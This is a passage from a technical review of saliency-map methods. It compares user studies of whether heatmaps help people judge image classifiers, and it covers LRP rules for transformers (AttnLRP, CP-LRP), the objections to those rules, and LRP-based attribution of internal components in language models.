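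In LATEC, applying SmoothGrad or VarGrad to the basic methods did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness, contrary to what Hooker and colleagues found with ROAR. SmoothGrad mainly made the maps less complex. LATEC does not retrain the model as ROAR does, so the two results may measure different properties.

We can't decide which property matters by using more metrics. Li and colleagues compared methods by faithfulness, localisation, false positives, sensitivity and stability, and no method did best on all five.

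### Do the maps help people?

Chaszczewicz points out that even with a perfect metric, someone would still have to show that people draw correct conclusions from looking at a saliency map. Two experiments tested this. One measured whether people could predict what a network would do, and the other measured whether they could tell when it was wrong.

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG-16 would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results: six where it had correctly detected the animal, three where it had missed it and three where it had detected one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples, and half saw the network's scores, so some saw both and some saw neither. Participants earned a £0.50 bonus for each correct prediction.

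Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). That is about 8.5 correct answers out of 14 instead of 7.7, where guessing would give 7. The maps made people notice particular features the network responds to. In one of the paper's examples, a map for "train" marks the rails. In another, a photograph without a train contains similar lines that may have caused the same label. But noticing these features helped people little in predicting the result for a new photograph.

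The LRP rule may have limited the benefit. The researchers chose a task with several labels per image partly because a map could then show which parts of the image support each label. But they used LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, and Sixt and colleagues found that this rule produces almost the same map for every class on VGG-16. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a composite rule could do. No group saw uninformative maps either, so part of the small gain could come from anything that draws attention to details.

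Nguyen and colleagues included such a control. They showed people a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw the output of a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw three similar training images of the predicted class. The main study had 320 participants, at least 30 per condition. A third of the photographs were correctly labelled, a third were mislabelled, and a third contained small changes designed to fool the network.

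| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly in how much they helped people, so maps that explained the classifier had no significant advantage over maps unrelated to it. The training images helped more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the training images than with nothing extra.

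Heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers left out the manipulated photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. People who saw only the confidence score judged 84.8% of labels correctly, compared with 80.8% for a fixed confidence threshold alone. With a heatmap, the figure rose to as much as 88.8%. But all three kinds of heatmap, including one that didn't depend on the classifier, were 6 to 8 points above the threshold. Much of the benefit may come from drawing people's attention to the object so they can identify it themselves, which a heatmap can do even if it isn't faithful to the classifier.

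The study also compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores for the same maps, including the pointing game. The scores correlated poorly with accuracy, so a high score does not guarantee that a map will help someone catch the network's mistakes.

A map can also increase people's trust without helping them. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake reviews with assistance from a classifier. Highlighting words increased people's trust in the classifier's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

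These experiments cover few of the methods compared here. Alqaraawi's group compared one LRP rule with no map, and Nguyen's group dropped the gradient and Integrated Gradients after the pilot. Neither main experiment included SmoothGrad or Guided Backpropagation, so the results can't show whether the cleaner look of those methods' maps helps people predict or check a network.

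## Does the comparison hold for transformers?

The comparison holds only partly for transformers. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients run on them unchanged, but Guided Backpropagation has no obvious definition for them, and LRP needs new rules. With those rules, LRP has outperformed both gradient-averaging methods at finding the words and pixels that affect the output, although LRP's developers ran most of the tests.

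### What attention changes

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. In a language model, each token stands for a word or part of a word. In a vision transformer, as Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) explain in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, each token stands for a square patch of the image, and one extra token collects the information for the logits. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It multiplies each query by all the keys, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values:

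$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query. Attention therefore multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, whereas a convolution multiplies its input by fixed weights. Softmax is not piecewise linear, and neither is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Most transformers also replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

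Guided Backpropagation modifies the backward pass at ReLUs. If a model has no ReLUs, software that changes only the ReLUs returns the plain gradient. One could instead set negative signals to zero at each GELU, but the attention layers would still need a rule, and the sign of a signal is harder to interpret there. The signal that reaches an attention weight is the signal from above multiplied by a value, so its sign also depends on the value's sign. Raising one input to a softmax raises that input's weight and lowers all the others, so the softmax's derivatives always have both signs.

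SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients can be applied to transformers because they need only the model's gradients. For text, SmoothGrad adds noise to the token vectors and Integrated Gradients interpolates between them, because words themselves are discrete.

### The rules of AttnLRP

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derive the missing LRP rules in *AttnLRP*. They approximate each operation by a linear function plus a constant, then divide relevance among the terms in proportion to their values. The constant acts as a bias and absorbs a share of the relevance, which they include in the total that must be conserved.

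**Softmax.** Let $x_i$ be the inputs, $s_i$ the resulting weights and $r_i$ the relevance that arrives at each weight. The rule is

$$R_i = x_i \Big( r_i - s_i \sum_j r_j \Big)$$

For example, a softmax turns the inputs 1.10 and 0 into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight has a relevance of 4 and the second has none, the first input receives $1.10 \times (4 - 0.75 \times 4) = 1.10$, the second receives 0, and the remaining 2.90 goes to the bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this bias by noting that a softmax over $N$ inputs outputs $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero. Earlier LRP variants assigned all the relevance to the inputs. In an example on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model, two such variants produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

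**Products.** Gradient × input credits each factor with the whole product, so two factors together receive twice the relevance that arrived. AttnLRP gives each factor half. For the attention weight $A_{ji}$ in $O = AV$, this means

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, r_{jp}$$

and the value $V_{ip}$ receives the same terms, summed over $j$. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and −2, the output is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. If its relevance is also 2.5, the two weights receive 1.5 and −0.25, the two values receive the same, and the total is still 2.5.

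**Normalisation.** Doubling a token's vector leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so gradient × input sums to nearly zero and the bias would absorb practically all the relevance. AttnLRP treats the normalisation's denominator as a constant, so each entry keeps the relevance it received. Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as part of CP-LRP, an earlier LRP variant for transformers that also treats the attention weights as constants.

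The mathematical framework doesn't require these choices. Achtibat and colleagues linearise the softmax at its actual input and keep the bias. For normalisation, they linearise at zero and either drop the bias or share it among the inputs. They have reasons for the difference, including numerical stability, but a different choice would give a different map.

AttnLRP passes all the relevance of a smooth activation's output to its input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule and notes that early LRP implementations for transformers left out the MLPs, the fully connected blocks between attention layers. In gradient terms, the rule replaces the slope of the GELU with the ratio of its output to its input, $\Phi(z)$. At $z = -1$ the slope is −0.08 and the ratio is 0.16, so LRP keeps the sign of a signal that the true gradient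 would reverse.

AttnLRP is fairly close to gradient × input when it uses LRP-ε in the linear layers. It uses the true derivative at the softmax, half the derivative at products and the ratio of output to input at activations, and it treats the denominator in normalisation as a constant. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as the input multiplied by a gradient with altered local derivatives. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to each operation in the graph that automatic-differentiation software records, to handle different architectures.

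### Faithfulness on vision and language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps by setting pixels or whole token vectors to zero, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. They measured the area between the two resulting logit curves. A random order scores about 0, and higher is better. They used 3200 ImageNet images for the vision transformers (ViTs) and 4000 text samples for LLaMa 2-7b, which either classified film reviews or predicted the next word of a Wikipedia article.

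| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 | LLaMa, reviews | LLaMa, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 | – | – |
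| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scores highest in every column, but on the vision transformers its attention rules contribute little. CP-LRP scores within 0.2 of AttnLRP when it also uses LRP-γ in the linear layers. The researchers chose the rules and γ values for these models by a grid search that used the same kind of removal test, so the scores for both LRP-γ versions may be somewhat too high. Because γ has a large effect, a poor result for "LRP" on a transformer, such as the one in LATEC, is hard to interpret without knowing which LRP rule was used.

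On LLaMa, AttnLRP uses LRP-ε throughout, so γ is not used. CP-LRP already achieves most of the gain over gradient × input on Wikipedia. AttnLRP's rules inside attention then raise the score from 7.85 to 9.49. Applying the product rule in the MLPs, which also multiply two computed quantities, raises it to 10.93.

The researchers also had two models answer questions about a passage and checked how often each saliency method gave its highest score to a token in the correct answer. On Mixtral 8x7b, the rate was 96% for AttnLRP, 68% for Integrated Gradients, 56% for gradient × input and 47% for SmoothGrad. On Flan-T5-XL, it was 94% for AttnLRP, 10% for Integrated Gradients, 60% for gradient × input and 5% for SmoothGrad. This localisation test assumes that the model relies on the answer itself and not on the words around it.

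SmoothGrad's scores near or below zero are weaker evidence about the method than they seem. The test measures attribution by setting inputs to zero, but the researchers didn't multiply SmoothGrad's averaged gradient by the input. In the linear model $2x_1 + 2x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, both gradients are 2, yet setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it. Multiplying SmoothGrad by the input would have made the comparison fairer. The researchers did tune the noise level, though they used only 20 samples per map.

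### Integrated Gradients and the choice of a text baseline

Achtibat and colleagues also gave Integrated Gradients only 20 steps. That is the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient, and a zero-vector baseline may need far more steps because of normalisation. A version of normalisation for a single number shows why:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 10^{-6}}}$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, reaches 0.995 at $x = 0.01$, and is nearly flat after that. An input of 1 should score almost exactly 1. Twenty equal steps give 0.0005, because even the first step lands on the flat part, and 300 steps give only about 0.1. A real transformer is less extreme, since its skip connections carry values past the normalisation. Still, anyone who uses a zero baseline on a language model should check that the scores sum to the change in output.

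A second prompt can serve as the baseline instead. Researchers who study the internals of language models often compare two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as "The athlete" and "The athletes". The scores then explain why the model's output differs between the two. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so every word that the prompts share scores zero, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. The prompts also need the same number of tokens for their vectors to line up. With a zero vector as the baseline, every word can receive a score, but the sentence is compared with an input that no one would type.

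### Objections to the new rules

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, using the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. A network can compute it as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ or as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, and the output is 24 either way. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, which gives scores of (6, 6, 12) in the first case and (12, 6, 6) in the second. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (8, 8, 8) in both.

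The same researchers compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT with film reviews, using leave-one-out scores (the change in output when a single token is removed) as the standard. CP-LRP agreed with these scores better than AttnLRP did, especially when the researchers ignored the softmax only in the middle and later layers. One explanation they offer is that a linear approximation of the softmax misses the large effect of removing a token.

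This result is compatible with the removal tests by Achtibat and colleagues, which remove many tokens in sequence. Ancona and colleagues had already found that the scores that best predict the effect of removing one input can be poor at predicting the effect of removing many. So the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP depends partly on whether a user wants to know the effect of removing one input or many.

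Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Revisiting LRP*: earlier LRP variants gave no separate score to information about each token's position. Transformers add this information because attention by itself ignores word order. In models such as BERT, the first layer receives the sum of a word vector and a position vector. The proposed rule splits the relevance of each entry in proportion to what the two vectors contribute, so if the word contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, the position gets a quarter. Many newer models, including LLaMa, instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and the rule assigns relevance to these rotations in every layer.

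Bakish and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms AttnLRP on both text and images. They prove that their rules for transformers conserve relevance, but the final map adds up only the positive scores. If a token has one entry of +5 and another of −5, the map gives it a score of 5. The displayed scores therefore no longer sum to the logit and cannot show evidence against it.

### LRP inside language models

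Researchers have also compared gradients and LRP on internal components as well as inputs. Activation patching measures a component's effect directly by running the model on one prompt, overwriting the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and recording the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component, so attribution patching estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces that gradient with LRP's coefficient and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

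They used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must work out which of two people received an object. The second prompt in each pair swaps the names, and the output measure is the difference between the two names' logits. The table shows the correlation with activation patching, first for the gradient and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
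|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
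| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than a pixel-removal test, because activation patching inserts activations that the model produces on another prompt. The experiments used no special rule for attention. On the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they changed the true gradient only by fixing the denominator in normalisation and using the ratio at activation functions, so these two changes account for the whole rise from 0.006 to 0.956 on GPT-2 Large.

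RelP's correlations are lowest on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger ones. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so RelP could rank components correctly and still get the size of every effect wrong.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with Integrated Gradients on Pythia-70M, using each method to find the small set of internal features the model needs to match a verb to its subject. The two sets reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well on new sentences, but Integrated Gradients used ten steps while RelP needed only one backward pass. RelP did better when the researchers looked for neurons instead of features.

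### Does the old objection to LRP apply?

The z+ rule makes the maps for different classes alike because its shares are never negative, but AttnLRP's can be. LRP-ε allows negative shares, the softmax rule subtracts relevance, and a negative value in attention produces a negative share. The vision version sets γ to 0.05 in most linear layers, which lets most negative contributions through. The rank-1 theorem therefore doesn't cover these rules. But LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also has negative shares and still converged on VGG-16, so whether AttnLRP converges has to be measured.

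Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness, computational efficiency and the usefulness of LRP for studying hidden neurons. Neither they nor Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared maps for different classes across a dataset or randomised weights. RelP does offer indirect evidence of class sensitivity. Its scores explain the difference between two logits, and they would be unlikely to match activation patching so closely if the backward pass had lost the distinction between the two names.

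Integrated Gradients has at least passed a weight-randomisation test on a transformer, since its attributions on BERT changed as soon as Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised the top of the network. AttnLRP's high faithfulness scores are not a substitute for such a test, because Guided Backpropagation also did well in an occlusion test on convolutional networks.

### Present practice on game-playing agents

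Convolutional networks are still common in agents that learn to play video games from the screen. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used saliency maps to track what such agents rely on as they train. They mainly used LRP because its maps are sharp and concentrate on objects, and they repeated the key results with the gradient, SmoothGrad and a method that alters parts of the image.

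Sharpness is a weak reason to prefer a saliency map, but the study's design makes its conclusions depend less on how the maps look. The researchers add up the scores within each object, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong, and average the totals over 50 frames. They use the same frames throughout training, so a change in the totals must come from the network's weights rather than from edges in the picture. The gradient and SmoothGrad use the same derivatives, so their agreement adds little evidence; agreement between LRP and the method that alters the image is more informative. The researchers also test their readings of the maps against the agents' behaviour, for instance by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout and measuring how well each agent plays.
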